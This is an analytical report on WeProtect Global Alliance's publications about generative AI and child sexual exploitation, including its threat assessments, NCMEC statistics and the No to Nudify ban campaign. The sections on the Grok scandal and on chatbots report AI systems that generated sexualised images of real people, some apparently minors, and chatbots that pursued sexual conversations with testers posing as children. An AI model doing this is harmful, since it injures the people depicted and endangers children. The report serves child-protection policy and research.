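# WeProtect Global Alliance on generative AI and child safety

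## What is WeProtect Global Alliance, and what has it published on generative AI?

WeProtect Global Alliance ("the Alliance") is an international membership body that works against the sexual exploitation and abuse of children online. It has more than 350 members, including governments, technology companies, charities and intergovernmental organisations. Since 2023 it has warned about generative AI (AI systems that produce new text, images, audio or video) because offenders use it to make abuse imagery and to approach or threaten children.

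### Origins and members

The Alliance formed when two government initiatives merged. The European Commission and the US Department of Justice ran one, the Global Alliance Against Child Sexual Abuse Online. The UK Government created the other, WePROTECT, in 2014, according to the European Commission's *We Protect Global Alliance to End Child Sexual Exploitation Online*. The Alliance names Baroness Joanna Shields, who still sits on its management board, as WePROTECT's founder.

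The merged body was at first part of the UK Home Office, the interior ministry. In slides from 2019, WeProtect Global Alliance set out a plan to leave by March 2020, with enough philanthropic money in hand to cover the short term. The consultancy PA Consulting helped design the two-year transition, which it describes in *WePROTECT Global Alliance*. The independent organisation began work in April 2020. According to its *Who we are*, it is a Dutch foundation with a UK subsidiary.

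The Alliance reported 321 members at the end of 2024 in its *2024 year in review* (2025), after Morocco had joined as the 103rd government, and 345 in *Reflections on 2025* (2025). Joining is free, so the total is a poor guide to how much members do. The Alliance's Policy Board seems to have had the same concern. Its December 2025 minutes (WeProtect Global Alliance, 2025) record a new three-year plan that shifts emphasis from the "breadth" of membership to the "depth" of engagement. Members will fall into three levels (provisional, core and strategic). There will still be no mandatory fees, but the Alliance will encourage voluntary contributions of money, skills or help in kind.

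### Who runs it and who pays

A Global Policy Board, chaired by Ernie Allen, meets twice a year to agree the Alliance's direction. The June 2026 version of WeProtect Global Alliance's *Governance* lists members from UNICEF, the UK Home Office, the European Commission, the United Arab Emirates' interior ministry and the office of Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. Google and Snapchat's owner, Snap, also have seats. The US Government seat is listed as "to be confirmed", a noticeable gap because the Justice Department played a part in the Alliance's origins.

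WeProtect Global Alliance's *The Secretariat team*, a page updated in August 2026, puts the permanent staff at "over 12". Executive Director Iain Drennan has led the team since 2020 and previously ran the Home Office's international work on child sexual abuse.

WeProtect Global Alliance's *Annual report 2024* shows income of about €2.02 million. The Oak Foundation, a philanthropic funder, gave €874,000 of that and the European Union €513,000. Thorn, a US non-profit that develops child-protection technology, gave €187,000, and Snapchat about €50,000. The *Annual report 2025* puts the Dutch foundation's own income at €1.68 million, down from €2.01 million, despite €250,000 in gifts from private individuals. Government grants fell from €527,000 to €114,000, probably mostly because of a drop in EU money, since the earlier figure is close to the EU's 2024 grant. The Board has set a target of raising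 £10 million by 2029.

Thorn and Snap both fund the Alliance and sit on its board. Snap provided less than 3% of the Alliance's income in 2024, which is hardly enough to determine its views. Still, some of the technology companies that the Alliance advises help set its priorities.

### What it can and cannot do

The Alliance has no legal powers, so it cannot fine a company or order the removal of an image. It also does not run a hotline. Other organizations do that work. In the UK, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) finds and assesses abuse imagery and seeks its removal. In the United States, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, where companies report suspected cases.

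The Alliance works by persuading people and bringing them together. In December 2024, 27 countries attended a meeting of its Global Taskforce of government members. That year it also responded to consultations by the Australian regulator and by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. The Alliance says it influenced the wording on violence against children in the United Nations' Global Digital Compact, though such influence is hard for outsiders to verify.

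Its most practical product for governments is the Model National Response, a voluntary framework for judging whether a country has the laws and services it needs. It covers policy and governance, criminal justice, victims, society, industry, and media and communications. The International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, a member organisation, has used it to assess capabilities in five countries, and officials from Kazakhstan and Namibia have described how it shaped their national work.

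### The basic terms, and why new images escape hash matching

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) is any image, video or other material that shows the sexual abuse or sexualisation of a child. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM that someone has made or altered with generative AI, whether or not it depicts an identifiable child. A nudifying tool is an app, or a function of a general AI system, that turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image.

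Two further terms describe what offenders do directly to children. Grooming means making contact with a child and building trust to sexually abuse or exploit them. Sexual extortion means threatening to share sexual images to obtain money, more images or sexual acts. The images can be real or fake, so an offender with a nudifying tool can threaten a child who never sent anyone an intimate picture.

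Much of the existing defence against CSAM relies on hash matching, which finds copies of known abuse images by comparing short codes, called hashes, computed from the images. When a hotline analyst confirms that a photograph is CSAM, software computes its hash, and the hotline adds the hash to a list that it shares with platforms. If someone later uploads a copy, the platform computes the hash again, finds it on the list and blocks the file without anyone having to look at the picture again.

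Now suppose someone generates a new abuse image and uploads it. The platform computes its code as before, but no analyst has seen the image, so its code isn't on the list. The check finds no match, however obvious the content would be to a person. If a user reports the image and an analyst adds its code to the list, the system can catch later copies, but the first upload has already gone through.

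Hash lists also miss newly taken photographs, so the weakness is older than generative AI, but generative AI increases the volume of new images. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence and GenAI*, the issue page on its website, warns that offenders can derive hundreds of abuse images from a single picture. Each of those would need its own entry on the list. The page therefore calls for detection systems that recognise synthetic abuse imagery from patterns in the content. Hash lists remain useful for their original purpose, detecting known images that are shared again.

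### The starting point: the 2023 Global Threat Assessment

Every two years the Alliance publishes a Global Threat Assessment, a report on child sexual exploitation and abuse involving technology. The fourth edition, *Global Threat Assessment 2023*, came out on 17 October 2023 and was the first to treat generative AI as a current threat. It combined existing studies with 26 interviews, case studies and data from outside organisations, and a committee of 15 experts guided the work.

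The report's figures on AI were small. In five weeks of 2023, the IWF investigated 29 reports of web addresses with suspected AI-generated abuse imagery and confirmed seven. Some of the imagery showed children aged three to six. Thorn found that photorealistic computer-generated imagery made up less than 1% of the abuse material in files from a sample of offender communities, although the volume had risen consistently since August 2022. The report also described offenders using generative AI to script grooming and extortion and to avoid detection.

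From this it concluded that generative AI "represents a paradigm shift". Seven confirmed web addresses are thin support for a phrase like that, and the evidence of the time said more about direction than about scale. The direction turned out to be right. For 2025 alone, the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a count of 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic abuse. (That is a count of files and the 2023 figure is a count of web addresses, so the two do not yield a growth rate.)

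The 2023 report gave several reasons why synthetic imagery matters even if no real child appears in it. The strongest is that officers often cannot tell a generated image from a photograph, so they have to investigate every report in case a child is in danger. As synthetic images multiply, this delays help for children who are being abused now. This argument does not depend on any view of offenders' psychology. The report also raised the possibility that such imagery could feed fantasies, lead some viewers to more active abuse and make the sexualisation of children seem more tolerable. There is also a legal difficulty, because many countries ban depictions of child sexual abuse whether or not a real child is involved, but some do not.

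The report suggested three measures for existing tools: developers could use hash lists to remove sexual content from their training data, authorities could agree on a standard way to classify computer-generated abuse imagery, and generated images could carry watermarks that make them easier to detect. But a hash list can only pick out known abuse images, so it would leave most other sexual content in the training data. Watermarks and filters also work only if developers choose to use them, and the report noted that offenders were already exploiting open-source image generators, which people can run outside the control of the company or group that released them.

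The Alliance's larger answer was safety by design, which means building protections into a product before release instead of adding them after harm occurs. It already had general reasons for wanting this, and generative AI added another. AI was still a secondary theme in October 2023. The Alliance's press release, *Alarming escalation in child sexual abuse online revealed by Global Threat Assessment* (2023), led with an 87% rise in reported CSAM since 2019 and a finding about the speed of grooming on gaming platforms, with AI third. The Star's news report, *Child sexual abuse material online 'has doubled since 2019'*, mentioned AI in half a sentence.

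### A dated guide to the main documents

The Alliance's later texts on AI serve different purposes. Research reports gather evidence that readers can check against the sources, campaign material aims to move an audience, web guidance outlines a problem for general readers, and a joint statement sets out what several organisations were willing to sign. The Alliance made the film and the issue page itself, but produced each of the main research reports with a partner. PA Consulting's *Global Threat Assessment 2023* (2023) presents the 2023 assessment as part of a continuing partnership with the Alliance that goes back to the 2018 edition.

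- December 2024, the Abu Dhabi summit. More than 1,000 people from 108 countries attended in person or online, and the interior ministry of the United Arab Emirates co-hosted. WeProtect Global Alliance's *2024 Global Summit Report* is a conference record: it summarises what speakers said, including in sessions on AI-generated CSAM and on using AI against abuse. The summit also issued a call to action, which asked governments for laws that do not depend on a particular technology and asked companies to support safety by design.

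- December 2024, the *Evolving technologies horizon scan*. The Alliance and Thorn launched this research report at the summit. It draws on 300 experts to look five to ten years ahead at generative AI, predictive AI, encryption, quantum computing and other technologies. Its subject is the future, so it should be read as informed opinion.

- January 2025, the film *Protect Us*. This is campaign material, a short film with actors about the misuse of AI against children. WeProtect Global Alliance's *New film exposes AI's role in online child sexual exploitation* (2025) gives the premiere as 17 January at the DLD conference in Munich, although the Alliance's review of 2024 says that it had already premiered the film in Abu Dhabi.

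- December 2025, the *Global Threat Assessment 2025*. A team from the CPC Learning Network at Columbia University researched and wrote this edition, according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *Fact Sheet Global Threat Assessment 2025* (2025). The expert committee included people from the IWF, UNICEF and the Tech Coalition, an industry association of technology companies working on child sexual exploitation online. AI is much more prominent here than in 2023. The report contains the Prevention Framework, a table of preventive actions by area and stage, and an explainer for young people accompanies it.

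- February 2026, *No to Nudify*. Seven organisations, the Alliance among them, wrote this joint statement calling for a global ban on nudifying tools. INHOPE's *Unifying Voices Worldwide* (2026) names all seven; INHOPE is the international association of hotlines.

- July 2026, the AI issue page. The Alliance last updated this web guidance on 8 July 2026. It explains the main risks and lists six areas for action: detection tools, law, international cooperation, the responsibilities of technology companies, education and research. The date at the foot of the page is misleading as regards the numbers. Its headline figure for reports to NCMEC is from 2023, and its account of the rise in AI-generated CSAM still follows the 2023 assessment, so a reader who wants current data should go to the 2025 edition.

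The Alliance does not publish all of its work on AI. It sends its members an update on policy and legislation every six months. In 2024, researchers from Anglia Ruskin University briefed its company and charity members on AI-generated CSAM in closed meetings.

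## What AI harms does the Alliance describe, and how strong is its evidence?

The Alliance describes five main kinds of harm from generative AI: wholly synthetic abuse imagery, altered pictures of real children, sexual extortion with fake images, abuse between peers, and a looser group of harms involving chatbots. The evidence is solid where police or hotline analysts have examined actual cases, but thin for the chatbots that offenders supposedly run. The largest AI figure the Alliance quotes, from NCMEC's CyberTipline, turned out to consist mostly of reports unrelated to AI-generated imagery.

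### How the Alliance made its 2025 report

WeProtect Global Alliance's *Global Threat Assessment 2025* (2025) gives the fullest account of these harms. For the report, a Columbia University team reviewed academic studies and other reports published in English between January 2023 and October 2025. The team also interviewed 32 people from different sectors and regions in June and July 2025, surveyed 77 experts in September, and drew on four workshops with young people and survivors. Alliance members and other organisations supplied case studies.

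Consulting experts is a reasonable way to collect what they know, but it doesn't measure how common any harm is. The 77 experts answered questions about which preventive actions should come first, not about how often abuse happens. The interviews filled gaps in the literature, but the references identify interviewees only by sector ("Industry", "Academic"), so readers can't tell how many of them made a given claim.

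The Alliance acknowledges three limits to its evidence: the restriction to English, the short time for collecting data, and possible bias in the choice of interviewees and case studies. The language limit is probably the most serious, because most data on CSAM already come from platforms in rich countries.

### Synthetic images and altered photographs

People clearly trade in AI-generated CSAM. In February 2025, the EU police agency Europol dismantled a Danish-run platform that distributed it. The operation, called Cumberland, led to 25 arrests, and investigators identified 273 suspects and seized 173 devices across 19 countries. The 2025 report also cites an IWF finding that users of one forum shared more than 3,500 synthetic or digitally altered sexual images and videos of children in a single month. The Alliance's issue page gives another IWF figure of over 20,000 AI-generated images in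 a month on one dark web forum. We can't infer much about the wider internet from either figure, or a trend from the two together.

WeProtect Global Alliance's 2025 report describes offenders who share custom AI models trained on real abuse material. Calling an image from such a model "synthetic" can suggest that nobody was hurt, but the model learned from photographs of real children, even though the child shown may not exist. The report is more accurate on this point than the Alliance's issue page, which states that generative AI lets offenders create content "without involving real children".

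Other images show identifiable children. Offenders make new abuse images from old ones, so someone whose abuse ended years ago becomes a victim again. With a nudifying tool, they need only an ordinary photograph. Casework supports the Alliance here. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* reports more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025. In many of these cases, the offender was someone in the child's life with direct access to them.

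In the first half of 2026, children themselves sent 420 reports to the UK service Report Remove about images of themselves that they believed someone had faked or altered to look explicit. They sent 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. These numbers are small, but they don't include children who told nobody.

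To show how common this is, the Alliance relies on Thorn's finding that 1 in 17 adolescents report being victims of deepfake sexual imagery. But both the Alliance's 2025 report and the accompanying fact sheet give the figure without a country, sample size or age range. It may be a good estimate for the group Thorn surveyed, but readers have no grounds for treating it as a global rate.

### Extortion and abuse between peers

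Offenders increasingly make fake images for sexual extortion from public photographs, according to NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025). NCMEC has also seen cases where an offender made a fake image after a child refused to send a real one.

The harm is real, but its scale is unknown. The Alliance writes that generative AI has "fuelled" financial sexual extortion, and it cites about 100 reports a day in 2024. That figure and the 2025 average of 137 a day in NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* both cover all financial sexual extortion, whether the images are real or fake. Many of those cases still begin when someone with a fake account persuades a teenage boy to send a real picture. The issue page also mentions more than 20 youth suicides in the United States, but the FBI linked those to sexual extortion in general. AI may well be making extortion worse,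 but these figures can't show whether it is.

The survey evidence on peers mostly measures whether children have heard of cases. In its January 2025 press release for the film *Protect Us*, WeProtect Global Alliance cites a Thorn finding that 1 in 10 children know of peers who have used generative AI to make intimate images of others without consent. A whole school can hear about a single incident, so far more children could know of a case than have made such an image or appeared in one.

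NCMEC's casework provides firmer evidence. It describes high-school students making fake nude images of other students, mostly girls, often as a prank and with devastating effects on those depicted. The 2025 report includes research finding that many children who share sexual images of their peers do so out of boredom, to be funny, or because of expectations about masculinity. That research covers image-sharing in general, but the same motives seem likely to apply to nudifying tools. If they do, treating every child who uses these tools on peers as a sexual offender would be a mistake.

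### Chatbots: three different claims

The discussion of chatbots tends to run together three claims that need different evidence.

**Offenders use bots that pose as children.** The Alliance mostly asserts this. In the press release for *Protect Us*, it warns of offenders who "deploy chatbots that mimic children's behaviour with chilling accuracy" and adds that such tools speed up grooming, but it gives no source, case or number. In the 2025 report, it describes chatbots as tools that can impersonate children or adults and lists them among the technologies that offenders are turning against children. It cites a UNICEF article, but *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* (Firmino and Vosloo, 2025) is about commercial companion apps, which offer children a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner. The article is therefore poor support for a claim about offenders who run their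 own bots to reach children. The claim is still plausible, since NCMEC lists fake accounts made with generative AI among the ways someone might approach a child.

The 2025 report states that **some offenders test grooming strategies on chatbots that behave like children**. The evidence for this claim is slightly stronger. The report cites interviews with academics and two IWF items whose titles concern abuse imagery and the AI models that produce it, but it describes no specific case and gives no count. NCMEC confirms that generative AI can simulate an explicit chat with a child, so the practice is possible, but that doesn't establish how often offenders use it to prepare for contact with real children.

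**Chatbot products sexualise conversations with children.** This harm has the best evidence, most of it from outside the Alliance. Digital Watch's *Experts warn of sexual and drug risks to kids from AI chatbots* describes a test in which researchers posed as 12- to 15-year-olds on Character AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. They logged 669 harmful interactions. Sexual exploitation was the largest group, with nearly 300 cases of adult characters pursuing romantic relationships. The Australian regulator eSafety examined four companion services and found that none had meaningful age checks, although many such chatbots can produce sexually explicit conversation. *Parent Advisory* (2025), from the campaign group ParentsTogether Action, warns of grooming risks from Meta's chatbots on WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook.

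Tests by adults who pose as children show how a product responds when someone tries to elicit harmful content, but not how often ordinary children encounter such content. Others can repeat these tests, but no one can do the same with the claim about offenders' bots. The Alliance's 2025 account of AI threats treats chatbots mainly as tools for offenders. Based on this evidence, its case would have been stronger if it had put the risks from the products themselves first.

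### The film *Protect Us*

The 17-minute film *Protect Us* tells its story from the perspectives of three young people. One scenario is about sexual extortion, one about AI chatbots, and one about deepfakes and nudification. According to WeProtect Global Alliance's *‘Protect Us’ film communications toolkit*, the film draws on real cases.

It calls on governments to regulate AI tools strictly and make safeguards mandatory. Technology companies should monitor for misuse, adopt ethical practices and be open about what they do to stop abuse. Parents should learn about the dangers, keep an eye on what their children do online and talk to them about it.

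The film can show what a harm is like for a child, and it is not presented as research. The accompanying material is weaker. The toolkit refers to a growing number of AI cases with victims as young as 11. According to the press release, INTERPOL, the international police organisation, reports a 30% rise in case backlogs as investigators struggle to tell real victims from generated ones. Neither document cites a source for these claims. The largest figure in the release, 300 million child victims in a year, covers all online sexual exploitation and abuse, not only cases involving AI.

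### What the NCMEC figures count

NCMEC began to track AI-related reports in 2023. It received about 4,700 that year and 67,000 in 2024, which matches the 1,325% rise that the Alliance quotes. In the first half of 2025 it received 440,419, up from 6,835 in the same months of 2024.

These are counts of reports, not of images or children. One report can contain many files, several reports can concern the same picture, and some are about a text conversation with no image.

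These reports also cover very different events. Companies report to the CyberTipline on a standard form with a single box marked "Generative AI". Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that companies tick that box for several reasons. The file may be AI-generated, or a user may have typed a request for abuse imagery or uploaded a known abuse image as part of a request. The company may also have found old abuse photographs in the data it was collecting to train a model. NCMEC can't tell these cases apart unless the company adds a note.

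A Bloomberg investigation in January 2026, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), showed that most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon's screening of AI training data. Amazon had gathered the data from outside sources, including the public web. It checked the files by hash matching, removed the matches before training and reported them. The company said none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. It had also set the matching threshold loosely to avoid missing anything, which produced "a high percentage of false positives", so many of the reports probably involved no abuse material.

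Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, put Amazon's share at 380,000 of 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of 2025, or 78%. (The 485,000 comes from The New York Times and is higher than NCMEC's own 440,419. Nobody has explained the gap, so the percentage is approximate.)

NCMEC has since broken down the whole year. It received about 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, and NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) sorts them as follows:

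| Type of report | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|
| From Amazon AI Services, with no usable information | 1.1 million |
| Users altering or manipulating CSAM files with AI, without text prompts | over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little detail to know what happened | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate CSAM from an uploaded image and a text prompt | over 30,000 |
| CSAM found in training data by other companies | over 12,000 |
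| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | over 7,000 |
| Other uses, such as chat-based grooming or abuse | over 3,000 |

About 182,000 of these reports, or 12%, involved someone who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to. In January, two months before NCMEC published this breakdown, Pfefferkorn concluded that "there never was a massive increase in AI-CSAM". That conclusion now looks too strong. Excluding Amazon's reports, the categories add up to about 330,000, nearly five times the 2024 total from all companies. The 330,000 figure also seems inconsistent with a senior NCMEC official's remark, in the Bloomberg investigation, that other companies' reports came in "really, really small volumes".

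The 2024 figure may have the same flaw. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had set up this reporting channel in 2024, and Pfefferkorn notes that Amazon AI Services filed 30,759 reports that year. It is unclear how many of them carried the AI mark. If all of them did, the rise from 2023 to 2024 without Amazon would be about 670%, roughly half the percentage the Alliance quotes.

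Counts by people who viewed the images are better evidence of AI-generated CSAM. NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated between January 2023 and December 2025. The companies that submitted the files had flagged only about 11,000, so the tick-box count misses a lot of AI imagery, and it also includes reports about other things.

Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF's analysts identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. These counts cover only still images, so the 2025 figure is lower than the IWF's total of 8,029 images and videos. The counts depend on how many analysts there are and where they look, so they don't measure everything in circulation. But a trained analyst judged each image to be illegal, and the counts rose steeply.

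### How the Alliance used the numbers

The Alliance published its report in December 2025, seven weeks before the Bloomberg investigation, so it could hardly have known about Amazon. NCMEC's announcement of the 440,419 reports had not mentioned the company either, and an NCMEC official had said there that the statistics "represent children experiencing unthinkable harm". NCMEC had written of reports of generative AI "related to" child sexual exploitation, and the Alliance's executive summary keeps that wording. Twenty pages later, however, the Alliance mistakenly describes the same reports as "involving AI-generated child sexual exploitation content", though most of them did not involve such content.

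WeProtect Global Alliance's *AI* (2025), an explainer for young people, cites the 440,000 reports to encourage them to report what they see. It tells them they are not alone because "many people have already taken action". Members of the public sent the CyberTipline only about 170,000 reports of every kind in all of 2025, so companies must have filed most of the 440,000, and the bulk came from Amazon's scans. The advice to report is still good, but the figure doesn't show that many people have done so.

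The Alliance gives two different overall totals for reports to NCMEC in 2023. Its issue page gives 31 million reports of suspected CSAM, and its 2025 report gives 36.2 million. The Alliance doesn't explain the difference, though the lower figure may leave out other kinds of exploitation. AI-related reports made up fewer than one in 6,000 of all reports in 2023 and only 0.3% in 2024, but the press release for *Protect Us* connects the 31 million with AI tools that "make it easier to create and share such material".

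The Alliance addresses much of this in its 2025 report, which clearly warns that reporting trends often reflect the capacity and practices of those who report, not the true scale of harm. Rising numbers can be partly good news if companies are detecting more abuse or more children are coming forward. Duplicates and misclassified files push counts up, while encryption and hidden platforms push them down. Figures from NCMEC, the IWF and INHOPE are compiled using different methods, so they should not be added together. One industry interviewee said it is "really impossible to give an accurate scale of the issue".

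These warnings are right, and the Amazon reports support them, but the Alliance did not always follow them. The executive summary calls reliable global prevalence data "elusive", then states on the same page that the prevalence of AI-generated abuse images has "increased exponentially". The fact sheet describes an "explosion" in AI-generated CSAM and lists the 1,325% rise as its first data point, without a caveat.

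## What does the No to Nudify call demand, and what has followed?

No to Nudify asks every government to outlaw nudifying tools within two years and asks companies to act at once. The EU and the UK have since passed narrower bans. The UK government had announced its ban before the statement appeared, and the EU added its own to a bill already under negotiation. The statement deals well with apps built to undress people but is vague about general image models, which can do the same when their safeguards are poor.

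### The Grok scandal

Seven organisations launched the statement on Safer Internet Day, 10 February 2026. They were the Alliance, Child Helpline International, INHOPE, the IWF, NCMEC, the Dutch organisation Offlimits, and Safe Online, a fund for protecting children online. Their press release opened with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok also answers users publicly on the social network X.

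In August 2025 xAI added a "Spicy Mode" for adult content to Grok's website. Over the following months, users on X increasingly asked Grok to undress people in photographs. The European non-profit AI Forensics collected 20,000 of the images that Grok posted between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting for content. According to its report, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), 53% showed people in minimal attire, mostly women. About 2% showed someone who looked under 18, though not necessarily in minimal attire. Users could get such images with a plain request, without tricking the system.

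A much larger figure has since become standard. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors*, an AI-generated incident summary, puts the total at around 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, of which 23,000 probably depicted minors. The summary doesn't explain the method. If about half of Grok's images were sexualised, as the AI Forensics sample suggests, Grok would have had to make five or six million images in twelve days. That is possible, but AI Forensics didn't measure total output, so the 3 million figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

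The campaign's press release, Safe Online's *Global coalition tackles AI nudification tools, Grok & others*, wrongly describes the three million sexualised images as "nude", since many sexualised images show people in bikinis or underwear. The release also presents the 1,325% rise in AI-related reports to NCMEC as a rise in abuse imagery.

xAI and X had made their main changes before the statement came out. On 9 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers, which AI Forensics criticised as making money from the capability instead of removing it. By 13–14 January the share of images showing minimal attire had fallen below 10%, and on 15 January X announced measures to stop Grok's account from making intimate images of people. But Grok's separate website and app had been producing far more explicit material, and on 20 January AI Forensics found that Grok could still sexualise pictures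 of individuals. By then Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok, and authorities in France, the UK and California had opened investigations.

### Who signed

The statement has 107 endorsers. The press release names the European Commission and Amnesty International among them, but neither is on the signatory list that INHOPE and its partners published with the text. The release also names Save the Children, but only its Finnish branch is on the list. The list does include INTERPOL and the British children's charity NSPCC.

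The error about the Commission matters most because the Commission was one of the bodies the campaign was trying to persuade. On the day of the launch, the Internet Watch Foundation's *CSA partners from around the world join forces* (2026) urged the Commission to make nudification apps a prohibited practice under the EU's AI Act. Digital Watch's *Global coalition demands ban on AI-nudification tools over child-safety fears* nonetheless repeated the claim that the Commission and Amnesty had joined.

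The list of signatories stayed open, and Child Helpline International's *Statement Calling for Ban of Nudify* now gives the total as more than 430. The original 107 include two industry bodies, Germany's Bitkom and an alliance of mobile operators, but no major AI developer. Apple and Google, which run the main app stores, are also not among them.

### What the statement demands

Governments have two years, until February 2028, to meet the call's demands. Every jurisdiction should outlaw the development, distribution, possession and commercial use of nudifying apps, and of nudifying functions in other AI systems. Companies, their owners, developers, platforms and individuals should face criminal and civil liability if they enable or profit from nudified images. Governments should also require platforms, app stores, hosting services and internet providers to block access to these tools, and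 should fund or organise media literacy programmes that cover them.

Under the No to Nudify call, companies get no transition period and should not release any product, model or feature "capable of generating nudified deepfakes" without "proven protections". They should detect and block nudified content of children by sharing hashes across platforms, building safeguards into models and scanning proactively. They should also remove nudifying tools from app stores, hosting services and third-party integrations, cut off payments, report offenders, and publish their findings and enforcement actions. Institutions and citizens should report the tools and refuse to tolerate them.

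Signatories read the ban differently. Thorn's *No to nudifying tools* (2026) leaves possession out of its summary of the demands and objects to technology built "with the purpose of" making non-consensual intimate images. It adds that laws will differ between countries and need careful drafting. Purpose is a much narrower test than capability, and the choice between them decides how the ban would apply to most AI systems.

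### Three cases

**A dedicated nudifying app** is the easy case. It fails either test because its developer built it to undress people and advertises it for that. Nearly every demand applies. Prosecutors can charge the operator, app stores can remove the app, and payment companies can stop processing its sales. The remaining problem is enforcement, because the operator may be anonymous or live in a country without a ban. Blocks by app stores and internet providers are most useful here, since they don't depend on finding the operator.

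A general image model is a harder case. One user may ask it to change the background of a holiday photograph, and another may ask it to remove the clothes of the person in it. Almost any model that can edit pictures of people realistically is "capable of" the second task to some degree, so how the demand applies depends entirely on the meaning of "proven protections". The statement doesn't define that phrase, set a test or an acceptable failure rate, or name anyone to judge the proof.

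No capable model could pass if "proven" means that no image ever gets through. Filters that stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts would still let through a thousand images in a million attempts. AI Forensics, which wants much stricter regulation, accepts that developers cannot eliminate every harmful output, because these systems don't always respond to a request in the same way. But it says outsiders can check whether a company installed filters and classifiers and how well they work. That seems right, and it suggests a workable test in which independent testers try ordinary requests and known ways around the safeguards, and the developer publishes the failure rate and fixes what they find. Grok would have failed such a test in December 2025 on the first ordinary request.

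**Downloadable model weights** are the files that contain a trained model. Once people have copied them, the developer can't recall them or add a filter to each copy, and there is no central service to block. The statement's demands still apply to hosting sites, which can delete versions adapted for nudification, and to the people who made and shared those versions, whom prosecutors can pursue. For copies already on private computers, only the ban on possession applies. Banning every model capable of nudification would make offenders of many people who use image models for ordinary purposes, so the ban is only reasonable if it is limited to models built or adapted for abuse.

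### Legitimate uses and children

The signatories say nudifying "serves no good purpose" but also ask for "clear exemptions for legitimate use". These are consistent if the first refers only to undressing people without consent, but the signatories don't say so or give an example of a legitimate use. The European Union had to specify such uses when it wrote its own ban. Its *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows for images made with the depicted person's explicit consent, medical simulations and clothing try-on applications. On CSAM, it allows for police work and for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system produce prohibited material. Without the red-teaming exemption, a developer could break the law by testing its own safeguards.

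It is difficult to ban possession of nudify tools without criminalising children. The Internet Watch Foundation acknowledges that children often make these images themselves, so a plain possession offence would apply to a 14-year-old with the app on a phone. Thorn found that one in five young people believe it is legal to make a deepfake nude of someone else, including a minor, so many of them would be breaking a law they didn't know existed. Lawmakers could limit the offence to adults, or punish only those who make and supply the tools. The second option is simpler and targets the people who profit from the tools. But in many countries, a child who makes a sexual image of a classmate already breaks the laws on CSAM. To protect such children from prosecution, governments would also have to change those laws or how prosecutors use them.

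### Too broad or too narrow?

EU lawmakers accepted that banning these tools interferes with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business. They defend their ban as proportionate because the part on intimate images covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and because general systems need only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The statement contains no comparable limits, so a law that followed its wording would be harder to defend as proportionate.

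The demand for proactive scanning also raises a privacy problem. The statement calls for "privacy-preserving" detection but doesn't specify where companies should scan. Scanning private messages or files on a phone is more intrusive than scanning pictures that users post publicly. Hash matching can't find a newly made nude, so companies would need classifiers that assess unfamiliar pictures. Classifiers make mistakes, and in private conversations a mistake can expose an innocent person's intimate photograph to a stranger.

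Critics who side with victims say the bans cover too little. Belén Luna Sanz, a women's and digital rights advocate quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock and bans nudification tools* (2026), objects that the EU protects adults only if they are identifiable in the image. AI Forensics argues that laws focused on sexually explicit content don't cover other abuse, such as a fake picture of a Muslim woman without her hijab or of a woman in a bikini.

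The EU's prohibition on intimate images excludes partially nude pictures in which intimate parts remain covered, such as a picture of someone in a bikini. It therefore probably would not apply to many of the Grok images of adults that caused the scandal. A broader definition would include them, but it would also include more satire and ordinary image editing. The case for the narrower definition is reasonable, but the ban does not fully address what happened on X.

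### The EU and UK laws

The Commission proposed the EU bill, a package of changes to the AI Act, in November 2025. Greens/EFA, the green group in the European Parliament, credits its own initiative for the nudification ban in Parliament's position. Negotiators reached a deal in May 2026, and Parliament approved the final text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The abstentions are weak evidence of how much support the ban had, since the same package delayed other parts of the AI Act. ComplexDiscovery reports that the Civil Liberties Union for Europe attacked the package for those delays. No to Nudify may have added pressure, but nothing in the record shows how much.

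Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned the sale or launch of AI systems whose intended purpose is to make such intimate images or CSAM. The ban also covers other systems if the prohibited output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. This standard is far more usable than "proven protections", though regulators still have to decide what counts as sufficient.

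They will also have to deal with downloadable models. Deleting one line of code to turn off a model's filter probably isn't a "significant technical modification", in which case the developer can't rely on that filter alone. Under the law, developers are also expected to correct misuse after release, but only as far as is reasonable given how they distributed the system, and the law specifically mentions open-source releases.

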